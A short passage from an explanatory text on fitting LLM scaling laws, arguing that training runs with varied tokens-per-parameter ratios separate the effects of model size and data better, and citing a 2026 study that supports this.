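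Whatever the result, the developer can add the new runs to the data and fit again. This helps most if the earlier runs all had similar numbers of tokens per parameter, because the effects of N and D are hard to separate from such runs. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) compared fits to runs with varied ratios of tokens to parameters with fits to runs with fixed ratios, using models with 5 million to 77 million parameters. The fits to varied ratios predicted held-out results better in 97.3% of the comparisons.
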